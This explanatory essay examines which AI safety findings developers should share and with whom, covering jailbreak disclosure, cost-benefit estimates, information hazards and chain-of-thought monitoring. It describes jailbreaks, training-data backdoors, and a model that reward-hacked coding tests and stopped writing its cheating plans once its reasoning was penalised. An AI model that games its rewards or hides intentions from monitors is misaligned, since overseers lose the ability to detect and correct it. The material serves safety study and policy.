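# Which AI safety findings are worth sharing, and what to do about those that are not

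## What a safety finding is and who might be told of it

A safety finding is anything learned about how an AI system can cause harm or how to prevent that harm. AI developers make these findings while training and testing their models, and so do government testers, academics, and amateurs who try to get chatbots to produce harmful output. Whoever makes a finding has to decide whether to share it, with whom, and in how much detail. This is difficult because knowing about a flaw helps some people fix a system and others abuse it, and because findings vary widely in how many people could put them to good use.

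Suppose an AI developer makes two findings. The first concerns a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. During training, the developer penalises the model whenever that reasoning mentions a plan to cheat on the task. The model stops mentioning such plans but keeps cheating, because the penalty has taught it to keep its intentions out of the reasoning, the only place the developer could have read them. The second finding comes some weeks later, when the company's testers find a prompt that bypasses the protections on a model it has already released and gets the model to help with a cyberattack it would ordinarily refuse to assist.

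Every developer whose models reason in writing could use the first finding, since any of them might be about to introduce the same penalty. A government laboratory that judges models partly by reading their reasoning would want to know that a clean transcript may mean less than it seems to. A criminal could do almost nothing with it. The company that owns the model can use the prompt to find and close the gap, but until it does, anyone who wants help with a cyberattack can use the prompt too. Another developer could try the prompt on its own model. It might work there, or it might do nothing because that company built its protections differently.

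### The vocabulary of testing

The testers in the example were red-teaming, which means making deliberate, authorised attempts to get a system to fail. They found an exploit, a specific, working way to make a particular system do what its safeguards should prevent. An exploit is a jailbreak if it consists of inputs to the model and gets the model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. People also use "jailbreak" more loosely. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, notes that some "jailbreaks" only get Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a user's messages. Anthropic doesn't try to stop these, and publishes the instructions itself.

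A safeguard is a measure that blocks harmful use. Examples include training a model to refuse, account checks, monitoring, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic uses all of these together on its Fable 5 model. The cybersecurity classifier sorts requests into four groups, from prohibited work such as writing ransomware to benign work such as debugging. Anthropic has set it to block some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through.

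Developers stack safeguards in this way because each one sometimes fails. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers who get ten attempts still bypass safeguards about half the time, even though developers have become better at training models to resist attack. Developers should therefore expect to learn of new exploits regularly, and they need a set process for handling them.

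A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking, while a narrow one may unlock a single kind of task. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that anybody can look up. Barton-Cooper works at the research programme MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, so both have a professional interest in how companies treat such reports. Narrow jailbreaks can have large consequences too. According to the same paper, an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyber tasks led the US government to shut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anthropic has since restored access worldwide.

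The options for dealing with an exploit also depend on whether the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, are public. Most of the best-known models run on their developers' own servers, so the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, run a copy and alter it. That copy has no account checks or classifiers unless the user installs them, and the developer cannot recall it. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, notes in its summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report that misuse of these open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. The 2025 edition of the report estimated that they trail the leading closed models by less than a year. Reporting an exploit to the developer of an open-weight model may improve the next version without changing existing copies.

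### Kinds of finding

Some findings concern general failure mechanisms, ways of going wrong that do not depend on one company's product. *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article in the security trade publication Help Net Security, describes two examples. In the first, researchers trained a model to give insecure coding advice, and it later produced unsafe instructions in areas unrelated to code. In the second, an attacker who slips a few hundred malicious documents into a model's training data can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until something triggers it. A developer who has never worked with these models can still act on either finding, by checking its own training data or by testing more widely after a narrow round of training.

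Evaluation designs are ways of measuring what a model does. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, mentions evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. Dual-use prompts are requests that could as easily come from a defender as from an attacker. The Forum is an industry body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange safety information.

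| Kind of finding | What someone has learned | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A way to train, filter or supervise models that makes them safer | Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples |
| Evaluation design | A way to measure how a model behaves or what it can do | The Frontier Model Forum datasets for dual-use prompts |
| General failure mechanism | A cause of unsafe behaviour that many models could share | Training on insecure coding advice leads to unsafe answers on unrelated subjects |
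| Capability warning | That a model can now do something dangerous | A model finds software flaws that no other widely available model can find |
| Incident or near miss | That a system caused serious harm, or could have and did not | Criminals use a jailbroken model in a real intrusion; in a near miss, a monitor catches them before they get in |
| Specific exploit | A working way past the safeguards of a particular system | The alleged cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 |

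The imaginary developer's training lesson belongs in the third row and its prompt in the last. In practice the rows overlap. One afternoon of red-teaming might produce a prompt that works, a theory of why it works, a set of test questions for checking the fix, and evidence that the model has more information about some weapon than anyone had assumed. A tester who treats these as a single item has to publish or withhold the useful parts along with the dangerous one.

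### Who might be told

The possible recipients run from one company to everybody.

- The affected developer is the company whose model has the flaw, and usually the only party that can repair it. When its own staff make the discovery it already knows. When an outsider does, somebody has to tell it.
- Other developers may have the same flaw, or may be about to make the same mistake. They are also competitors. Under an agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025, companies may use what they receive for nine purposes only, all of them to do with safety or security, such as improving safeguards or designing evaluations.
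- Government bodies include regulators, security agencies and public testing institutes. They cannot patch a model, but they can warn others, compare companies and sometimes order a company to act.
- Researchers outside the companies, in universities and non-profits, can check a finding and work on the underlying problem. They generally need more detail than a regulator does.
- The public includes the people who use the model and the journalists who write about it. It also includes attackers, and nobody can take back what they have read.

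The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes two ways that governments receive information. In incident reporting, a company formally notifies an authority because an event has met criteria set in advance, usually in law. Information sharing is continuous, mostly voluntary, and goes in several directions. For example, a company might brief an agency on a new capability, or on early results from its own red-teaming, before anything has gone wrong. The Forum thinks that many near misses and false alarms will fall below any sensible threshold for formal reports, and that voluntary channels suit them better. Its members would have to file the formal reports, which is a reason to read its preference for narrow duties with some care.

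A tester also has to decide how much to tell each recipient. Someone who finds a jailbreak could give the affected developer the full prompt, tell a government agency only what the prompt makes the model do and how reliably, and tell the public, after the fix, that a serious flaw had existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something similar. They want developers to hear quickly about any jailbreak of their models, and policymakers, users and the wider public to learn that it exists once it is safe to tell them.

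### Where the question comes from

AI researchers have long put their work online, including their models. In an early exception, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, holding back the more capable versions of the model at first because it worried about misuse. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation at Oxford, treats that release as a case study in how researchers were trying out new ways of sharing risky work.

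Holden Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022) is an influential discussion of the wider question, which concerns knowledge of every kind. It addresses what Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, called the deployment problem. A company believes that it is close to building extremely powerful AI but cannot be sure that the result will be safe. Hurrying may cause a catastrophe, but holding back may let a less careful rival cause one. One measure he proposed for cautious companies and governments was "selective information sharing".

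He sorted information into three groups. Companies should spread some of it widely, above all awareness of the dangers and techniques that have worked for making AI safer. They should share some of it selectively, and his example was a demonstration of how powerful and dangerous a system might be. They should keep the last group entirely to themselves, such as code that would let a hacker deploy a dangerous system. A model's weights are the clearest example, since stealing them is in effect stealing the system.

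Safety knowledge, the first group, is thought to do good almost no matter who has it, because even a reckless company may change how it trains its models once it understands where the problems come from. By contrast, news of what the best systems can do may alarm people into caution, but it may also spur a rival to race harder or show that rival which abilities to aim for.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the groups overlap. Knowledge of how to keep an AI system from pursuing goals its makers never intended will often overlap with knowledge of how to build a powerful one. He suggested deciding such cases one at a time and sharing some findings only with companies that had shown themselves careful, but he did not say who would judge which companies those were. He also wanted companies to start practising early, using internal procedures to decide what to publish instead of a blanket rule, and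 he expected the first attempts to be clumsy. Rivals who cooperated would also have to take care not to break competition law. The Forum's 2025 agreement, with its permitted uses and antitrust provisions, looks much like what he had in mind.

His main worry, though, was AI that develops dangerous aims of its own. He wrote much less about people who misuse a well-behaved model, which is where jailbreaks matter most. A working jailbreak does not fit easily into his groups. He would share it as evidence of a danger, but it is also a tool that an attacker could use the same day.

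One view is that a specific exploit is of little use to anyone except the company whose model it breaks. On this view, an exploit depends on the details of one model and one set of safeguards, so a second developer learns almost nothing it can apply, while every extra copy is another chance for the exploit to leak. It follows that the affected developer should repair the flaw if it can. If it cannot, telling more people does not reduce the danger, and the right response is to restrict access or pause. Restricting access means limiting who can use a model or which of its functions they can use, up to withdrawing it altogether. Pausing means stopping the training, testing or release of a model until a stated condition is met.

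That claim has two parts, and either could be wrong without the other. The first is a factual claim about how much other developers gain from an exploit, which depends largely on transfer, meaning whether an exploit found on one model also works on another. The second is the inference that low sharing value justifies restriction or a pause, which needs further premises about how much harm the exploit could do and how soon anyone could fix it. Practice so far has been mixed. The US government responded to the alleged Fable 5 jailbreak by cutting off access. The Forum's members, meanwhile, report that they have been exchanging whole repositories of jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to make such exchanges routine.

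## Estimating what a finding is worth to others and what sharing it costs

People who disagree about whether to share an exploit may disagree about how many other models it works on, how likely it is to leak, and how much damage a leak would do. Writing the decision out as a calculation makes it easier to see where they differ. The calculation below is a way to keep track of these factors, not an established model, and all its numbers are invented.

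### A worked calculation

The benefit of telling one recipient is a × n × u × H, where:

- *a* is the chance that the finding applies to the recipient's system
- *n* is the chance that the recipient would not soon find out anyway
- *u* is the chance that the recipient can act on the finding and does
- *H* is the harm that this action averts

Each chance is conditional on the earlier ones, so *u* is the chance that a developer acts on a finding, given that the finding applies to its system and the developer did not already have it.

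Sharing also costs something. Someone has to write the finding up and remove confidential details. The company may lose customers, help a competitor, or hand evidence to someone who is suing it. And the finding may leak to an attacker, who may or may not use it. In full:

benefit = sum over all recipients of (a × n × u × H)

cost = preparation + commercial and legal loss + (chance of a leak × chance of misuse × damage)

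The cost-usefulness gap is a finding's benefit to its recipients minus the cost of sharing it. It is positive when the benefit is greater than the cost.

Suppose a developer has three findings it could share with four other developers, and H is 100 for each of those developers. The first is the training lesson from the earlier example, about penalising a model for mentioning its plans to cheat. The second is a near miss, in which a monitor stopped a model just before it deleted a customer's records. The third is a working exploit against the developer's own model.

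| | Training lesson | Near miss | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (applies) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| n (not known anyway) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| u (acted on) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Benefit, four recipients** | **80** | **60** | **14** |
| Preparation | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Commercial and legal loss | 9 | 25 | 5 |
| Leak × misuse × damage | 0.5 × 0.02 × 100 = 1 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 500 = 5 | 0.05 × 0.5 × 1000 = 25 |
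| **Cost** | **15** | **36** | **32** |
| **Gap (benefit minus cost)** | **+65** | **+24** | **−18** |

The training lesson applies to nearly everyone and is almost useless to an attacker. The near miss applies to fewer people, and most of the downside of sharing it comes from admitting to customers and lawyers that something nearly went wrong. The exploit takes little work to write up, but a leak would do a lot of damage, and at a = 0.1 each recipient gains only 3.5.

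With the other numbers fixed, the exploit's benefit is 140 × a, which equals the cost of 32 when a is about 0.23. Sharing the exploit therefore does more harm than good if it works on one in ten of the other developers' models, but is just worthwhile if it works on one in four. Researchers can measure this transfer rate before deciding whether to share. The training lesson breaks even at a = 0.15 and the near miss at a = 0.3, but their estimated values of a are well above those points.

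A more secure channel to the developers could also change the result. If it cut the chance of a leak from 5% to 1%, the exploit's cost would drop to 12 and sharing would come out slightly ahead even at a = 0.1. A safer channel can therefore partly make up for poor transfer. Adding recipients doesn't help. If the 5% chance of a leak is spread evenly over four companies, each one adds 6.25 to the expected damage and 3.5 to the benefit, so a fifth company would widen the gap.

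It is still worth telling the company whose model has the flaw. If an outsider finds the exploit, a is 1 for that company. Even with n and u left at 0.7 and 0.5, telling the company is worth 35, which is more than the whole cost of telling four companies. For an owner that takes reports seriously, u would be much higher.

### What a leak gives an attacker

The chance of misuse is probably the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out what it depends on in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which examines whether publishing AI research that people could misuse helps attackers more than defenders. A publication makes no difference to an attacker who would have made the discovery anyway, or to one who cannot put it into practice. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, able to apply the knowledge but not to discover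 it themselves.

The size of that zone depends on what the researcher releases. Scientific insight mostly helps skilled people who were close to having it themselves, while ready-made code for exploiting a software flaw helps people with hardly any skill. A jailbreak that works when pasted into a chat window is like the ready-made code, and an explanation of why it works is more like an insight.

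Shevlane and Dafoe assess the gain to defenders in much the same way, by asking whether defenders would have found out anyway, whether a fix exists, and how hard it is to get people to adopt it. Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders once the company has had time to prepare, because the company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time.

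They thought that misuse of AI would often resemble the lock problem because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals had used AI-generated speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and a software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

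However, their examples are generated text, fake voices and drones, not jailbreaks. A jailbreak of a closed model looks more like a software flaw, while one of an open-weight model is closer to the master key, because nobody can recall the model's copies.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that publishing something dangerous is acceptable because another group will publish it soon. Researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The same reasoning ought to apply to *n*. If five companies have all learned the training lesson, each might set *n* close to zero because it expects one of the others to announce it. Then none of them does, and the sixth company makes the mistake. A developer estimating *n* should account for the chance that recipients will discover the finding themselves, but not the chance that another company will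 tell them.

### Secrecy and its limits

Much of the vocabulary for the harms of sharing comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He distinguishes several types, including data, idea and attention hazards. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs to cause harm. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many known possibilities is the powerful one.

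All three can arise from one exploit. The exact prompt is a data hazard. If a company leaves it out and describes only the technique, an idea hazard remains. If the company says only that a model's safeguards fail on a certain kind of request, it still tells attackers where to look. That last risk remains even when every ingredient is public, as with the universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, because knowing which combinations work would save an attacker a lot of time. Removing detail therefore lowers the leak term in the sum but doesn't bring it to zero.

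Keeping quiet can also attract attention. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He lists ways that information can do harm, but deliberately does not estimate how common or serious they are or compare them with the benefits. Readers can therefore use his categories to notice costs they have missed, but not to decide whether those costs are large enough to justify silence.

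The strongest objection to secrecy comes from computer security, where specialists have argued for decades against "security by obscurity", or relying on hiding how a system works to protect it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply that experience to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that hiding a system's design may slow an attacker down, but a flaw exists whether or not anybody describes it, and someone else may find it. They add that papers about attacks teach other designers what to avoid.

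The estimated damage from a leak should include only damage that would not have happened anyway, so it is lower for a flaw that attackers are about to find than for one they would struggle to find. Other developers may also benefit from the lesson in an attack report even when the attack fails on their models. An estimate of *a* based only on whether the prompt transfers would leave out that benefit.

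According to Hall and colleagues, security professionals prefer graded disclosure, in which the people who can fix a flaw hear about it first, and expect a paper about an attack to also offer some insight or remedy. Hall and colleagues don't recommend publishing everything immediately, and their argument gives more support to sharing an explanation than to circulating a working prompt on its own.

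### When the recipients are rivals

Economists studied a similar problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging industries to set up centres for exchanging information about security breaches. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, model two competing firms. Each decides how much to invest in security, t, and how much of its security information to share, s, which runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. They then set their prices. The effect of these choices on the demand for firm i's product, when its competitor is firm j, is:

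tᵢ − k tⱼ + d tⱼ sⱼ − g(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Firm i gains customers by investing in its own security and loses some to firm j when firm j invests (k is a fraction below 1). The third term is the reassurance customers feel when firm j shares what it has learned with firm i. It grows with firm j's investment, because a firm that has invested more has more to share. The last term, g, is the loss from leaks. It rises as firm i reveals more about its own breaches and falls as firm j reveals more about its own, because some worried customers switch to the other firm.

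In this model the firms share some information and never all of it. They stop because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the cost of leaks outweighs the benefit by the time a firm is sharing everything, so the result is only as good as that assumption. More surprisingly, sharing and investment encourage each other: when one firm does more of either, the other responds by doing more of both. Closer competitors also share more than distant ones. What a firm shares makes its competitor's product more attractive, so the competitor can charge more and has less reason to start a price war. (Customers might not be grateful for that.)

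It is unclear how far this carries over to AI companies. The mechanism works only if customers notice that companies are cooperating on security and buy more as a result. If cooperation put customers off instead, the two firms in the model would share nothing. Businesses choosing an AI supplier may care about leaks and reliability, but they have no obvious reason to pay more because the supplier shared a jailbreak with its competitors.

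An earlier model by Gordon and colleagues (2003), which Gal-Or and Ghose discuss, is less encouraging. Under some assumptions about costs, firms that share information each spend less on security because they can free-ride on what others have learned. Similarly, an AI developer that received a steady flow of safety lessons might cut its own safety team. The models differ mainly because Gal-Or and Ghose allow security to increase demand, while Gordon and colleagues focus on the cost of breaches.

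Free-riding also appears in models of races to build a dangerous technology, though for a different reason. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models countries that must trade safety against speed. In one version, the loser also contributes to overall safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explain in a summary of the work that this makes a disaster more likely on balance. The loser takes more care because its choices now matter, but both sides get less of the benefit of their own caution and so shirk, much as countries do over carbon emissions.

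The racers in this model share responsibility for the outcome, not safety knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that policymakers could discourage shirking by, for example, sharing safety knowledge with the leader. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on competition between major powers, describes another use for sharing knowledge. A country that is behind may agree to give up one risky kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries in return. The sum above omits the benefit of securing such restraint.

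Warnings about capabilities are harder to value because a recipient might respond by speeding up, which would make H negative for that recipient. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but may cut corners if they learn that they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is the most dangerous option only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. If luck plays a larger part, openness is safer than letting each side guess. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh that also supports openness, because hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. These results are theoretical, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against putting much weight on any one model, including their own.

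### Why companies keep findings to themselves

The sum includes everyone's gains and losses, but a company bears only its own. In the near-miss example, the developer's preparation and commercial loss total 31, while the benefit of 60 goes to four competitors and their users. A sensible company might therefore keep quiet even though sharing would be better overall. Gal-Or and Ghose similarly conclude that a government would have to offer firms extra incentives to get them to share as much as would be best for society.

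*On closed-door AI safety research* (Barton-Cooper, 2025) examines why AI companies keep some safety research internal, drawing on public statements and conversations with current and former staff. Barton-Cooper is confident that the leading companies do this but much less confident about why, and thinks that ordinary reasons, which count here as preparation costs, probably explain most of it. Writing a good paper takes time, and teams are under pressure to improve the next model. A long series of small engineering fixes may also not seem worth publishing, even if together they make a real difference.

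Companies may also withhold safety findings for commercial reasons. A company may want customers to think of it as the only safe supplier. If it expects stricter regulation, it can gain by being ready before its competitors. It may not want to publish a safety technique it considers too expensive to use, since people would ask why the company wasn't using it. Publicising a problem without a solution also looks bad. Barton-Cooper calls withholding for reasons like these "safety hoarding".

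Some of these commercial losses are not losses to society. If customers leave one company for another after a near miss becomes known, the second company gains roughly what the first one loses. If the whole 25 in the near-miss column comes from customers switching in this way, the cost to society is 11 instead of 36, and the case for sharing is much stronger than it looks from the company's accounts. A fall in total investment in safety would still be a loss to society, because nobody gains from it.

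Barton-Cooper also accepts that companies should withhold some findings. Safety research can help a competitor build a more powerful model, and preliminary results can cause false alarms. Research describing how AI systems misbehave might end up in the training data of later models and encourage the behaviour. Barton-Cooper argues that the details of successful jailbreaks of sufficiently capable released models should stay out of the public domain too.

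People who have worked at OpenAI give different accounts of how much of its safety work gets published. Calvin French-Owen, who used to work there, wrote that most of it did not. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its work relevant to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). They may both be right, since French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as abuse and self-harm. But Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk, and Gao acknowledged that his freedom might not be typical.

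Google DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to a *Financial Times* report that Barton-Cooper cites. A senior researcher at Anthropic said that staff were generally free to publish, and that teams "do some calculus" comparing the usefulness of the work with the effort of publishing it. Unlike the sum above, that comparison leaves out the commercial and leak terms. This evidence is anecdotal, and nobody outside the companies can see what they have held back.

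There is better evidence of hoarding in the self-driving car industry. Barton-Cooper describes an interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), which found that people at these companies regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. The interviewees also worried that the way they stored and labelled data would reveal how their systems worked. One complained that cars from different companies kept collecting the same data in the San Francisco Bay Area.

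Staying silent can also be expensive. General Motors knew that an ignition switch could shut off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags, but took about ten years to recall the 2.5 million vehicles. It paid compensation for 124 deaths and forfeited $900 million to the US government. The parallel is loose, because this was a defect in the company's own product and not a lesson for competitors. Still, a company that considers the legal risk of disclosing a near miss should also consider the legal risk of having known about it and said nothing.

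### Sorting information by risk

Estimating the benefits and harms of sharing each finding would be slow, and several researchers have proposed categories that a company or government could apply in advance. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, should tell their counterparts in other countries. If sharing something seems helpful, she proposes that they then check whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security, and whether the information is commercially sensitive.

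Thurnherr's scheme has three tiers. The institutes should by default share evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an incident and advice on running an institute. They should decide case by case about detailed evaluation methods, early research results and forecasts of future models' capabilities. They should normally withhold reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, companies' proprietary information and test results for unreleased models. Those test results move to the middle tier once the model is released, and she thinks less detailed versions of some cyber reports might be shareable.

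*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) addresses a more difficult case, in which the recipient is a rival state. Joint work might improve the rival's AI, expose sensitive information or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in software that both countries use. The paper concludes that research on protocols and on ways to verify what another party is doing with its AI may be especially suitable for cooperation. Tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are riskier because they involve national security information.

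These proposals are more cautious about sharing techniques for making AI safer than Karnofsky, who would spread most of them widely. Bucknall and colleagues see a risk in cooperating on such techniques because some also make models more capable. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. For the same reason, an informal ranking of practices on which AI companies might collaborate rates red-teaming as less risky than alignment techniques, which are meant to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend.

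Duplication is another point of disagreement. Barton-Cooper considers it wasteful for several companies to do the same safety research privately. Thurnherr agrees that institutes should avoid unnecessary repetition, but she wants several of them to check some results independently, because if everyone uses the same methods, they could all make the same mistakes. The sum assigns little sharing value to a finding that recipients would have reached by themselves, but on Thurnherr's argument, letting them reach it separately can have some value.

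Many of the other differences depend on who receives the finding. A detailed weapons evaluation might be safe to send to an allied institute but not to a rival government. The schemes also focus on the dangers of sharing, and Bucknall and colleagues explicitly leave the specific benefits of each area for later work. Risk alone doesn't determine whether an item is worth sharing, because a low-risk item may be of no use to anybody and a risky one may be worth sending to a recipient who badly needs it.

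Categories can also be too broad. Knowledge of red-teaming practice, such as how to choose testers, how long to give them and how to score their attempts, could be useful to most developers and would be of little help to an attacker, so a low risk rating seems right. But red-team results include the exploits that the testers found, and a company that applied the same rating to them could end up circulating working jailbreaks. Thurnherr similarly would share evaluation standards by default, but not detailed methods for drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities.

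How to share red-team results also depends on the audience. Barton-Cooper's 2025 essay recommends withholding successful jailbreaks from the public, and the later proposal with Gleave recommends that developers exchange them routinely, which is compatible. In the worked example, a private exchange has a 5% chance of leaking, so the expected damage is 25. If the developer published the exploit before fixing it, the chance would be 100% and the expected damage would be 500. The benefit to the four other developers could not exceed 140, even if the exploit worked on all their models.

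## Methods, evaluations and general failure mechanisms: findings that other developers can use

The training lesson came out well ahead in the worked example because so many developers could apply it to their own models. Other developers can also use published tests and recipes for safeguards. They only need to be doing something similar to what the finder did, and don't need access to the finder's model.

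### Penalising a model for its reasoning

The hypothetical developer that taught its model to hide its plans resembles a real one. In March 2025, a team at OpenAI led by Bowen Baker reported on training a reasoning model to do programming tasks. The model earned a reward when its code passed a set of tests, and it found ways to pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. It often wrote its plan to do this in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before it acts.

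A second model served as a monitor. It caught more of the cheating when it could read the first model's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. The team then built the monitor into the training, so that the first model lost reward whenever the monitor found "bad thoughts". This stopped some of the cheating, but much of it continued, and the monitor missed it because the model no longer mentioned it in its reasoning. The team advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's chain of thought.

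The explanation lies in what the training rewards. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that this kind of training normally scores only the result. It changes the reasoning only where that helps the model reach a rewarded answer, so the reasoning can still contain things that training has removed from the answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Once the reward also depends on the reasoning, training pushes the model to produce reasoning that looks good.

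Korbak and colleagues also explain why a model writes informative reasoning. The transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something down. On a problem that needs more steps, it must use its text as working memory, so some of the reasoning has to appear there. On an easier problem, the model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and further training could remove that tendency. Even on hard problems, the model might leave out the reasoning that would reveal misbehavior.

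Their paper is also the clearest sign that other developers took up OpenAI's result. It appeared in July 2025, four months after the experiment, with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute writing as individuals. They warned that developers could lose readable reasoning even without a direct penalty. Training a model's answers to please human raters could affect its reasoning too, since many of the same weights produce both. Using a monitor to find and fix flaws in the training tasks could also affect it if, over several rounds, this favours models whose cheating the monitor doesn't notice.

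They asked developers to measure how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany a new model), and consider them when training and releasing models. For example, a company might return to an earlier version of a model if the newer version's reasoning was harder to read. They did not call for a ban on supervising reasoning. A developer might reasonably accept a small loss of readability if supervision made the model much safer, and they said that nobody yet knew how much pressure was too much.

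*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) supplies a prompt that any capable language model can use to score whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning covers the steps needed to reach the answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) recommended that developers, all else being equal, avoid training a model's reasoning to "look nice", and that they publish tests of that reasoning.

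Individual companies' accounts of their own training are patchier. Anthropic appears to have addressed the question for its Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 models but not for Opus 4.5. A company can also truthfully say that it puts no direct pressure on the reasoning without having checked whether another part of its training does so indirectly.

Companies that accepted the advice have also broken it by accident. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, lists three incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought). In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward system while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, smaller error affected Opus 4.6 near the end of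 its training, and before that a miscommunication led to a similar exposure for Opus 4.

OpenAI made a similar admission in May 2026. It had a policy against grading the chain of thought, largely because of its own experiment. It then used a new automated system to search its past training runs and found that some had given graders, the models that score transcripts, access to the reasoning. The affected models had all been released already, and included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

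OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its analysis of accidental CoT grading and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis. The reviewer says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the grading would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare events that the measurements could miss. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected training attempts, and the grader marked it down only then. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of attempts, so the penalty would apply to about 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) A run this large might still contain enough penalized attempts to teach the model to omit such remarks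 without changing its overall monitorability score. The reviewer tentatively puts the chance of roughly this kind of harm at 3%.

This history mostly concerns *u*, the earlier calculation's term for the chance that a recipient acts on a finding. Two companies knew about the danger and had staff who signed a joint paper about it, but still graded reasoning in models they released. A developer that wants to avoid the same mistake would probably benefit more from a practical description of how OpenAI's detection system works than from another statement of the principle.

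Some of the outside reviewers who graded AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) questioned the industry's reliance on readable reasoning because "detection is not prevention". Detection alone does not stop a model from acting, but a monitor that reads the model's plan before it is carried out can block the action. A stronger objection is that more advanced models may, according to Korbak and colleagues, learn to disguise their reasoning even when nobody trains them to.

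### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on August 27. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and reported the results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). Both teams used the companies' developer APIs, and each company relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models without all the protections of ChatGPT or the Claude app.

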